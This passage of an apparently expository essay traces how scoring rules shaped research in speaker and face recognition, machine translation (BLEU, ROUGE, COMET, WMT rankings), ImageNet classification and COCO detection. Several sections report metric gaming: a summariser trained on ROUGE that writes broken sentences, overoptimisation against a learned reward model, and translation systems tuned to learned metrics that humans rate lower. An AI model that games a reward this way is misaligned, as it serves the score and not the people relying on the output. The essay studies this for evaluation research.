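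In 2012, NIST put more emphasis on calibration. It required teams to submit log-likelihood ratios, applied the thresholds itself and averaged the cost over two target probabilities, 0.01 and 0.001. A team could no longer do well by tuning its system to a single threshold, because the same scores had to give good decisions at both thresholds.

The 2010 rule may also have changed how systems represented voices, but this is harder to establish. Around that time many teams adopted i-vectors, which summarise a recording as a short list of numbers, and error rates fell considerably. However, Najim Dehak and colleagues had presented an early version of the method in 2009, before the evaluation with the new rule. NIST kept the old settings for some secondary tests in 2010, but the same teams entered both kinds of test, often with the same underlying systems, so there is no unaffected group to compare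 them with.

### Reporting errors by skin type and sex

A maintainer can also make an error count for more by publishing scores that show which people it affects. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this in *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Face recognition is a different task, establishing whether two photographs show the same person, but companies often sold programs for both.

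Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labelled each by sex and by lighter or darker skin. In 2017 they tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Microsoft's had the lowest overall error rate, 6.3%, but its error rate was 20.8% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the photographs but accounted for roughly 70% of Microsoft's errors.

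They sent the results to the companies before publication. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
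| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 8.7% | not tested | 31.4% | 0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6% | not tested | 22.5% | 0% |

Within seven months of the first audit, all three companies it covered had released new versions, each with far fewer errors on the group that had the highest error rate. Microsoft announced in June 2018 that it had expanded its training and test data, with a focus on skin tone, sex and age, and had reduced errors for people with darker skin by up to 20 times.

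Amazon and Kairos had not been named, and their error rates for darker-skinned women in 2018 were within the range that the named companies had in 2017. Because the whole industry had access to better methods and more data over that period, this suggests that those advances alone don't explain the named companies' lower error rates.

Still, the comparison has a serious gap, because no one tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the companies at random. Microsoft and IBM were large firms with reputations to protect and enough researchers to fix the problem quickly, although Amazon had ample resources too. Amazon and Kairos could also read the first audit, so they were not entirely unaffected by it, which would tend to make its effect look smaller than it was.

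The repeated test also used the same photographs. A company that had seen the first results could have aimed its improvements at well-lit official portraits like these without improving as much on ordinary pictures. Microsoft's announcement suggests that its work was broader, but a second set of photographs would have shown whether all three companies' improvements extended to other pictures.

Even with these weaknesses, the audit provides better causal evidence than the speech records. The gains were so large and rapid that the audit most likely led the named companies to work on errors that their overall scores had hidden. However, the audit both reported errors by group and named companies publicly, and publishing the same figures without names might have had much less effect.

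### NIST's figures on face recognition

In December 2019 NIST published a study of face recognition in which Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people, taken mostly from police, visa and border records. They distinguished two errors that correspond to those in speaker recognition. An algorithm makes a false match when it accepts photographs of two different people as the same person, and a false non-match when it fails to match two photographs of one person.

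The groups differed mainly in false matches. When the algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. They were also more common for women than for men. Rates of false non-matches usually differed by much less than a factor of three.

Many algorithms developed in China did not have the high rate of false matches for East Asian faces. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka had no access to the training data, but suggested that developers might reduce the differences by using more varied data.

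An overall false-match rate can hide these differences because an algorithm normally uses one threshold for everyone. The same threshold may let through one impostor in 10,000 in one group and one in 100 in another. Raising the threshold reduces false matches in both groups but rejects more genuine pairs.

NIST has continued to test new algorithms and publish their false-match rates by age, sex and region of birth. In 2022 it also proposed ways to summarise the differences in one number, such as dividing the highest group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For three groups with false-match rates of 0.01%, 0.03% and 0.3%, the geometric mean is about 0.045% and the ratio is 6.7. Some algorithms in results published up to 2025 are far more accurate than those of 2019 but still produce many times more false matches in some groups than in others. The gap varies widely between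 algorithms.

NIST's main face recognition tables rank algorithms by their false non-match rate at a fixed overall false-match rate, and NIST reports demographic results separately. Unlike the error costs in the speech tests, the demographic results don't directly affect rank, so a developer can reach the top of the main ranking without narrowing the gap between groups. Government buyers may look at both tables, which would give developers a reason to narrow the gap, but the test results can't show how often buyers do this.

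It is also hard to tell from the records whether publishing group results changed research. NIST reported these results for every developer at once, so there is no comparison group like Amazon and Kairos. Newer algorithms also differ from older ones in their training data, size and methods, so the tables alone can't show whether a smaller gap in a later entry came from work on the gap itself or from general progress.

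## Machine translation and the BLEU score

Until the early 2000s, researchers who wanted to know whether a translation program had improved usually had to ask people to read its output. In DARPA's evaluations in the early 1990s, for example, readers graded translations for fluency and for how much of the meaning came through. These evaluations could take months, and the readers had to start again whenever the program changed. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy"), a formula that a computer could apply to any new output at almost no cost.

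### How BLEU works

BLEU compares a program's output with one or more professional translations of the same text, called references. It counts the word sequences they share, from single words up to runs of four. Here is an example with one reference:

- Reference: The committee will meet again on Monday morning to discuss the budget.
- Program: The committee will meet the Monday to discuss the budget.

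BLEU first calculates what share of the word sequences in the program's translation also occur in the reference translation. It "clips" these counts, so a sequence earns credit only as many times as it appears in the reference. If the program uses "the" three times and the reference has it twice, the third use earns nothing. Without clipping, a program could get full marks for single words by writing only "the" ten times.

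| Length of sequence | Number in the program's output | Matches after clipping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 words | 9 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 3 words | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 4 words | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |

BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product, and gets 0.541. A low precision at any one length lowers this mean sharply, so a program can't make up for scrambled word order by getting the vocabulary right.

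Precision alone would reward a program for leaving out every word it was unsure of. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has r, the penalty is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. With 10 words against 12 it is e^(−0.2), or 0.819. The sentence's BLEU score is 0.541 × 0.819 = 0.443, which researchers usually write as 44.3. The general formula is

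BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ),

where BP is the brevity penalty, pₙ is the precision for sequences of n words, and each weight wₙ is normally ¼.

A better translation can easily get a lower score. "On Monday morning the committee will hold another budget meeting" is good English and keeps the word "morning", which the program dropped. But it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so it scores zero. BLEU's designers expected such cases to even out, because the metric totals matches across the whole test set before calculating the precisions, and because a test can have several references.

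### How it became the official measure

In the first results, BLEU scores for five sets of translations from Chinese, two of them by people, correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of judges who spoke only English. Papineni (2002) described the metric as "cheap, fast, and good".

DARPA had paid for part of IBM's work on BLEU, according to Slator's *How BLEU Measures Translation and Why It Matters*. DARPA then commissioned NIST to build a scoring program based on IBM's method. George Doddington described NIST's version in 2002 and wrote that it was already the primary measure for translation research in TIDES, a DARPA programme. Each year, NIST evaluated translation from Arabic and Chinese into English for TIDES and published both BLEU scores and human ratings.

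### Tuning a translator to the score

Researchers soon began using the scoring rule to train translation systems. A statistical translation program of the time learned phrases from large collections of existing translations. It scored each possible output by adding up several weighted features, such as how often two phrases had corresponded in those translations and how much the output resembled ordinary English. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) showed how to choose the weights that did best on the metric the evaluation would use.

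*Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008) outlines how minimum error rate training works. The program first produces a set of candidate translations for each sentence. As one weight rises or falls, the metric changes only when a different candidate ranks first, so the procedure can calculate exactly how the score depends on that weight. It then combines these results across all the sentences and picks the values that give the fewest errors.

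Tuning the weights in translation systems became a research topic in its own right. *Parameter Tuning*, a page in an online bibliography of statistical translation, lists 47 publications devoted mainly to it. Tuning also meant that teams could have kept their programs and retuned the weights if NIST had switched to another metric that a computer could calculate.

It was much harder for rule-based systems to benefit from BLEU. They translated with dictionaries and grammars that linguists had written, so they had few weights to adjust and no particular tendency to use the same phrases as the reference translations. A team working on a statistical system could get a BLEU score for a new idea overnight. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined entries from NIST's 2005 Arabic evaluation. The six fully automatic ones were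 all statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same collection of translations, and most had weights tuned to BLEU.

Other factors besides BLEU contributed to the shift to statistical translation. IBM had been working on the approach since the late 1980s, when people still judged the results, and by 2005 researchers had far more translated text and computing power. No comparable evaluation relied only on human scoring over those years, so there is no way to tell how quickly statistical systems would have taken over without BLEU. BLEU's effect on how researchers worked is clearer. Callison-Burch and colleagues observed that papers routinely claimed better translation based on a higher BLEU score, without showing any translated sentences.

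### The case against BLEU

Callison-Burch and colleagues started with a weakness in the BLEU formula, which has no rule about the order of the matching pieces. Anyone can cut a sentence wherever two neighbouring words fail to match the reference, then rearrange the parts without lowering the score. A sentence with k words and b matching pairs of neighbours has at least (k − b)! such arrangements. The program's sentence about the committee has ten words and six matching pairs, so it has at least 4! = 24. One of them is "to discuss the budget the Monday the committee will meet", which also scores 44.3. Some sentences from a leading entry in the 2005 evaluation had more than 10⁷³ arrangements.

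"Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research" gave two cases in which BLEU had failed in practice. In one of them, an Arabic evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. The entry said that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference, and got no credit for this because the reference said he "would boycott" it. Across seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in how much meaning the judges thought the translations preserved. Without the entry the judges had ranked first, the figure rose to 87%.

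However, that entry wasn't fully automatic, because English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. The case shows that BLEU can badly underrate good translations, but not that it was holding back a better kind of program.

The other case concerned Systran, a commercial rule-based translator. Callison-Burch and colleagues compared it with two statistical systems on French text from the European Parliament. They trained one on the full collection of 14 to 15 million words per language and the other on a sixty-fourth of that, an amount chosen so that its BLEU score would be slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges graded 300 sentences from each system on five-point scales for fluency and for meaning. Systran had the lowest BLEU score, but the judges rated its translations far higher than that score implied.

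Part of the reason may be that the statistical systems were trained and tested on parliamentary proceedings. They had learned the stock phrases that the references were likely to contain, while Systran's linguists had written rules for French in general. Researchers who compared the two approaches only by BLEU would have concluded that a weak statistical system was better than a good rule-based one.

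Such mistakes could also put researchers off particular ideas. Several attempts to use grammatical structure, or to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word a writer intended, had failed to raise BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought these ideas deserved another look with human judges. Researchers did return to both. In 2007 Marine Carpuat and Dekai Wu, who had reported one of the failures, found a way of handling ambiguous words that raised BLEU, so the metric may have delayed that line of work but didn't end it.

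### The case for a cheap score

Even these critics wanted to keep BLEU. They thought its advantages were "still very strong", because automatic scoring allowed work that would otherwise have been impossible. They considered it suitable for tracking changes to one system, for comparing systems of similar design, and for tuning weights until a better metric appeared. They objected to using it to compare systems of very different designs, where it had scored Systran too low.

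A tuning run may need thousands of evaluations, too many for people to read the output each time. A score with known flaws could therefore lead to more progress than an accurate one available only twice a year. BLEU was also a fairly good target. When researchers later tuned the same translation system to each of several metrics, people tended to prefer the versions tuned to BLEU over those tuned to metrics that count the edits needed to match a reference. Companies found the results useful too. Google used Systran for most languages in its translation service until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system.

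BLEU tracked translation quality less closely as systems improved. In 2016, Google engineers trained a neural system to translate English into French, then trained it further with a BLEU-like score as the reward. In a comparison on 500 sentences, the BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16 after the extra training, while the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, was almost unchanged, going from 4.46 to 4.44.

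### Summaries that scored well and read badly

In 2004, Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE, a similar metric for summarisation. One version, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both the summary and a human-written reference, even if other words come between them.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher used reinforcement learning to train a program to write summaries of news articles that scored highly on ROUGE-L. They compared it with a version trained only to predict the next word of human summaries and another trained on a mixture of the two goals. Five people rated 100 summaries from each version on a scale from 1 to 10.

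| Training goal | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next word | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | **39.1** | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.9 | **7.04** | **7.45** |

The version trained only on ROUGE had the best score but by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, broken-off sentences, which could still contain matching words. This pattern fits Goodhart's law, and the experiment shows it clearly because the three versions shared the same design. However, the mixed version did better than the first on every measure, so the metric was useful as one part of the training goal.

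In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 64,000 comparisons in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used its predictions instead of ROUGE as the reward for training a summarization model. People preferred the resulting summaries to those written by the original posters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

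ROUGE picked the same summary as a human judge about 57% of the time for models trained to imitate human-written summaries, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for models trained on human preferences. A lab that had kept ROUGE as its main score would have struggled to see that training on human preferences worked.

The reward model had the same weakness in a milder form. When Stiennon and colleagues trained a summariser too hard against it, the predicted ratings kept rising while people's actual ratings fell. They limited the damage by penalising outputs that differed too much from the original model's. OpenAI later used the same method to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Here researchers changed the training goal because they no longer trusted the metric, without waiting for a maintainer to change a rule.

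### From BLEU to learned metrics

The main yearly contest in machine translation is at WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006 and is now a conference. People have judged the entries since the start, and the organisers based the official ranking on their judgements. The organisers changed the judging method several times. Judges at first graded or ranked sentences, and from 2017 they scored each one from 0 to 100. Since 2024, most have also marked every error as minor or major before choosing the score.

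These ratings became training data for a new kind of metric. Researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced COMET in 2020. It is a neural network that takes the original text, the translation and a reference, and predicts the score a human judge would give. Because it learned from earlier WMT ratings, it can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

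WMT also holds a contest for metrics, which ranks them by how well they agree with human judges. In 2022 its organisers, led by Markus Freitag of Google, titled their report *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task: Stop Using BLEU*. Learned metrics had matched the human ratings much better than BLEU across different kinds of text. The organisers could only recommend dropping BLEU, because researchers choose which metric to report in their own papers.

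### Systems tuned to the new metrics

Developers soon began to tune their systems to the learned metrics as well. One way is to generate many translations of each passage and keep the one with the highest score. Another is to use the metric as the reward in reinforcement learning.

In 2024 Unbabel's Tower system, which selected its outputs with learned metrics, came first in WMT's automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs. Human judges put Tower in the top group for eight pairs and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for nine. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) reported in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human-written references reached the top group for only seven.

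The gap widened the next year. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. The clearest case was Shy-hunyuan-MT, from the Chinese company Tencent. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that its training reward came partly from XCOMET-XXL, a successor to COMET, and partly from a language model acting as judge. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET, two other language models judging translations under similar instructions, and two more learned metrics.

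Human judges rated systems for 16 language pairs, and for 14 of these the organisers had used learned metrics for the automatic ranking. Tencent's system topped the automatic ranking for all 14. By average human rating, it was the best machine system for only one pair, English to Korean, and its median place was fourth. The table gives some of the results for translation from English, with human ratings out of 100.

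| Into | Tencent's human rating | Best machine system's rating | Tencent's place among machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2nd |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2nd |
| Ukrainian | 88.4 | 90.3 | 4th |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 4th |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 7th |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | joint 12th |

Tencent's system still did well, placing fourth out of about 18 and first among the smaller, openly released models. The automatic metrics had overrated it and underrated some others. In English to Russian, Claude 4 ranked 12th on the automatic metrics but fifth among the machine systems in the human evaluation.

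Egyptian Arabic is a special case because many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Metrics are likely to miss this error if they don't account for the target language. Excluding that language pair, trusting the metrics typically meant losing a few places in the ranking.

Kocmi and colleagues think Tencent's training method may explain the difference between the two rankings. They saw similar shifts for other entries, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection. They didn't have an untuned version of the system to compare, so it's impossible to say how many places came from the tuning. Human ratings are also noisy. On English to Chinese, different judges' scores for the same passages had a correlation of only 0.23. But random disagreement would move a system up about as often as down, and it can't easily explain why a system came first 14 times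 in the automatic rankings but only once in the human ones.

The organisers also used the automatic scores to choose which systems human judges would rate, about 18 for each language pair. A system that people would have liked could therefore be eliminated before anyone read its output. WMT (2026) changed this rule, announcing that people would rate every entry except obviously broken ones and that it would no longer publish a preliminary automatic ranking.

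Some official results from the same year's contest for metrics appear in *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its latest translation models. The table shows how well each metric matched human judgments about which systems were better, and then about which translations of a given passage were. A score of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Metric | How it works | Comparing systems | Comparing translations |
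|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language model as judge | **0.924** | **0.736** |
| chrF | matching runs of characters | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on pieces of words | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| COMET22 | learned | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET XXL | learned | 0.822 | 0.540 |

Four years after the call to stop using BLEU, a closely related metric predicted which system people would prefer better than COMET did. This could be because many developers had tuned their systems to COMET and its successors, while hardly anyone still tuned to BLEU. But the contest had also added languages on which the learned metrics had little training, and many of its references were now machine translations that people had corrected. Either change could have affected how the metrics ranked, and the results cover only eight language pairs.

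Language models used as judges did best, and developers are already building them into their systems. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Amsterdam entry that produces multiple translations of each passage. Language models then compare the translations two at a time, and the translation with the most wins becomes the official output.

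Tencent's main measure of progress is now the average of the marks given by two Chinese models acting as judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When *Hy-MT3* compares leading models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash itself comes first with 94.1 points, ahead of the runner-up's 92.1. With a different judge, built on an OpenAI model, it comes fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first.

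## Image recognition, from top-5 error to stricter measures

Image recognition has a milder version of BLEU's problem with paraphrases, since a picture may show several objects while the answer key names only one. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, therefore let programs make five guesses per picture. Researchers later adopted stricter rules, both for naming objects and for drawing boxes around them.

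### Five guesses at one label

The contest's main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. With more than a million pictures, labelling every object in each would have cost too much, so each picture had one label. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple. Nothing in the picture shows which fruit the label names. The contest allowed five guesses and counted an answer as right if any of them matched the label, so a program could name both fruits. Top-5 error is the share of pictures on which all five guesses miss. Top-1 error counts only the program's top-ranked guess.

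*Classification Under Ambiguity* (2021) points out that the organisers never explained why they chose five guesses per picture. A picture of one clear object needs only one guess, while a picture of a crowded desk may need more than five. Letting the number of guesses vary between pictures, while keeping the average at five, cut the error rate by about 37%.

At first the organisers also calculated a hierarchical error, which penalised some mistakes more than others. ImageNet arranges its categories in a tree, with broad ones such as "animal" above narrow ones such as dog breeds. The penalty for a mistake was the height of the lowest category that included both the guess and the true label, measured in levels above that category's most distant descendant. For example, the penalty might be 1 for confusing two breeds of terrier and 12 for confusing a dog with a container ship.

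From 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. All three measures had ranked the entries in the same order, and they considered top-5 the simplest and best suited to the data. But the developers of those entries had little reason to aim for milder mistakes, so the matching rankings don't show that the three measures would have led to the same research. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) found that two simple changes to training could make a network's mistakes less severe, though this had to be balanced carefully against top-1 accuracy. It also observed that interest in the subject had "nearly vanished" since deep learning arrived. Dropping the hierarchical error may have contributed, but deep learning took over in the same contest, and its large gains in accuracy could have drawn researchers away by themselves.

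### A change of method without a change of rule

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet contest with a 60-million-parameter neural network, later known as AlexNet. Its top-5 error was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using older methods. The Toronto team had used extra ImageNet pictures to train that entry, but still got 16.4% with only the contest's data.

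The vast majority of teams used similar networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014. The winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014.

The scoring rule is a poor explanation for this shift. Top-5 error was in use before and after it, and a lead of ten points is too large to depend on which secondary measures the organisers published. Russakovsky and colleagues credit faster chips, better software and the amount of training data. The contest supplied much of that data, about 1.2 million labelled pictures. ImageNet may therefore have redirected research more through its size than through how it counted errors.

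### How top-1 accuracy became the headline

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (Microsoft, February 2015) still gave top-5 error as its main result. Its 4.94% was slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised the task. By 2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues) gave its main results as top-1 accuracy and mentioned top-5 second. Yet *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) still called top-5 error the most widely reported ImageNet metric, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* tracked both top-1 and top-5.

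The move from top-5 error to stricter measures took several years, and no maintainer ordered it. The last ImageNet contest took place in 2017. Most papers already tested their models on ImageNet's 50,000 public validation images, so authors could choose which measure to report first.

Saturation is the most likely reason for the switch. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested had a top-5 accuracy of 96% and a top-1 accuracy of 83%, which left four points for improvement in top-5 and 17 in top-1. Top-5 accuracy also did little to distinguish good models from one another. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) lists three networks with top-5 accuracies of 93.7% or 93.8%, but with top-1 accuracies ranging from 77.1% to 77.6%.

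There was also a good argument that top-5 was too lenient. If the extra guesses only compensated for images containing several objects, top-5 accuracy on those images should roughly match top-1 accuracy on images with one object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that it was markedly higher, which suggests that the extra guesses also hid ordinary mistakes. This analysis appeared after many papers had moved to top-1, so it can't have started the change.

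The switch from top-5 to top-1 error probably had little effect on which methods researchers pursued. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* ranked 500 network designs by both measures and got the same order. Top-1 error made improvements easier to see, but they came from the same kinds of work.

### New pictures and new labels

Top-1 accuracy also brought back the problem of images that show more than one object. If a photo shows a strawberry and an apple but is labeled as only one of them, a program that names the other gets no credit. Several groups checked how far ImageNet scores could still be trusted.

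Recht and colleagues kept the scoring rule but tested models on 10,000 new photographs, collected from the same website and period by following the original procedure as closely as they could. As in the comparisons that Hardt describes, the order of the models barely changed, although accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. New top-1 accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so better models lost slightly less. If years of tuning to the old test pictures had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that the scoring rule also contributed, because many of the new pictures show several objects and top-1 accepts only one label.

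In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the pictures but replaced the labels. They used image models to propose labels, then asked five people to judge each proposal wherever the models and the original label disagreed. Under their rule, called ReaL, a model's top guess is right if it matches any label the judges accepted. They left out 3,163 pictures that ended up with no label.

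| | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with ReaL labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 56.36% | 62.88% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 76.10% | 82.94% |
| BiT-L (2019) | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | **88.38%** | **90.55%** |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

Noisy Student's lead over BiT-L almost disappeared on the new labels, and both models' predictions matched the new labels more often than the original labels did. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

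Part of the reason is that models had learned which of several correct labels the answer key was likely to use. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked a correct label at random would match the key on about 30% of these pictures, but Noisy Student matched it on 71%. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because the training and test pictures were labelled in the same way. Still, a rule that accepted any correct label would not have rewarded models for learning which one the key used.

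The two sets of labels could also favour different training choices. When Beyer and colleagues trained a standard ResNet-50 for 900 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy barely changed on the old labels (76.0% to 75.9%) but fell from 82.5% to 81.6% on the new ones. Removing doubtful training labels and letting the model predict several objects at once raised the accuracy of the longer training to 78.5% on the old labels and 84.1% on the new. A developer who cared only about the old score would therefore also have had good reason to make both changes.

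The new answer keys also needed correcting. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) used 20,000 validation pictures for which another group had listed several acceptable labels. A large Google model scored 96.3% on these, with 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed all the mistakes and threw out 298, because the model was right, the case was unclear or the label was faulty. This raised the score to 97.9%. A second model then made new predictions that nobody had reviewed, and checking them raised its score from 98.1% to 98.6%.

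A permissive answer key takes ongoing work to maintain, because a new model can lose points for correct answers that no earlier model gave. Someone has to review its mistakes before anyone can compare it fairly with the others. Vasudevan and colleagues recommended numbering each version of the labels and providing a way to re-score old models. They also proposed an extra test of 68 pictures on which top models made obvious mistakes, and the best model they tried got 42 right.

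### Why the old labels survived

Top-1 accuracy is still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and most papers still use the 2012 labels, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who study model errors have been quicker to change their metrics. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that missing labels explained up to 60% of models' top-1 errors, so it compared models using a measure of accuracy that accepts several labels per image.

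Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators relabel all 50,000 pictures again. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong and found that a third of the pictures needed more than one label. The table shows the effect on some of the models they tested, excluding pictures with no object from any ImageNet category.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
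| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP2-g | trained on pictures with captions | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | general language model | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | general language model | 71.0% | 77.0% |

With the new labels, EVA-02 stays first, but SigLIP2-g overtakes EfficientNetV2. Models trained on ImageNet's original labels gain least, as one would expect if they had already learned patterns specific to those labels. Switching to the new labels would therefore somewhat raise the relative scores of models trained on other data.

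That may not be enough to make researchers give up the old score. They need to compare new models with a decade of published results, and the corrected keys differ from one another. The share of pictures with several labels ranges from 11% to 33% across the keys, partly because some annotators look harder for small objects than others. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems have also proved that a benchmark can rank models reliably even with noisy labels. But random noise affects all models in much the same way, whereas the preference for "desktop computer" is a pattern that some models learn better than others.

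### How close a box has to be

In object detection, a program has to name each object and draw a box around it. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area it shares with a reference box divided by the total area the two cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The PASCAL VOC challenge, which began in 2005, accepted a box if its IoU was above 0.5. Its organisers deliberately set this threshold low because the reference boxes were inaccurate.

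In 2014 a group including Microsoft researchers released COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. The first paper, *Microsoft COCO* (2014), still used the 0.5 threshold, but the contest that followed averaged the score over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, and a program draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far right and 15 too low. The boxes share 85 × 85 = 7,225 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 7,225 = 12,775, so the IoU is 0.57. The box passes under PASCAL's rule. Under COCO's, it passes at the 0.50 and 0.55 thresholds and fails at the other eight. A detector that found and named every object, with no false alarms, but misplaced every box by this proportion would score 100% under PASCAL's rule and 20% under COCO's. The box would pass at 0.95 only if it were off by no more than about one pixel in each direction.

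### Methods built for tight boxes

The clearest sign that the new rule changed researchers' work is a technique that raised scores under the old rule but lowered them under the new one. *Inside-Outside Net* (2015), a detector, replaced each box with a weighted average of the boxes that overlapped it, which raised its PASCAL score from 76.5% to 78.5%. With a standard detector on COCO, the technique raised the score at IoU 0.5 from 39.9% to 40.3% but lowered the official average from 20.5% to 20.0%. Averaging helped find an object's general position but blurred its edges. For its contest entry, the team raised the overlap required for averaging from 0.5 to about 0.85.

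Other researchers changed how detectors were trained. Zagoruyko, Lerer and colleagues (2016) noted in *A MultiPath Network for Object Detection* that existing training treated every box with an overlap above 0.5 as equally good, and said that focusing on that threshold led to loosely fitting boxes. They trained six classifiers, for overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75, and averaged their outputs, explicitly to suit COCO's scoring rule.

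Training a detector with a higher threshold doesn't work well by itself. In *Cascade R-CNN*, Cai and Vasconcelos (2017) explain that too few candidate boxes pass the threshold to give the detector enough good examples. A detector trained only on good boxes also performs badly on the rough ones it receives in use. They instead trained a series of detectors with rising thresholds, each on the improved boxes from the one before. The combined system beat every other single model on COCO at the time. In a longer version of the paper, Cai and Vasconcelos (2019) reported that the method also produced more precise boxes on PASCAL and several specialised datasets.

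These papers are good evidence that the rule influenced particular designs, but it is harder to say how much of the overall progress it caused. The table gives COCO results for five detectors. The 2015 baseline comes from the Inside-Outside Net experiments, and the rest come from Redmon and Farhadi.

| Detector | Score at IoU 0.5 | Score at IoU 0.75 | COCO average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast R-CNN (2015 baseline) | 39.9 | 19.4 | 20.5 |
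| Faster R-CNN+++ | 55.7 | 37.4 | 34.9 |
| DSSD513 | 53.3 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
| RetinaNet (ResNet-101) | **59.1** | **42.3** | **39.1** |
| YOLOv3 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 33.0 |

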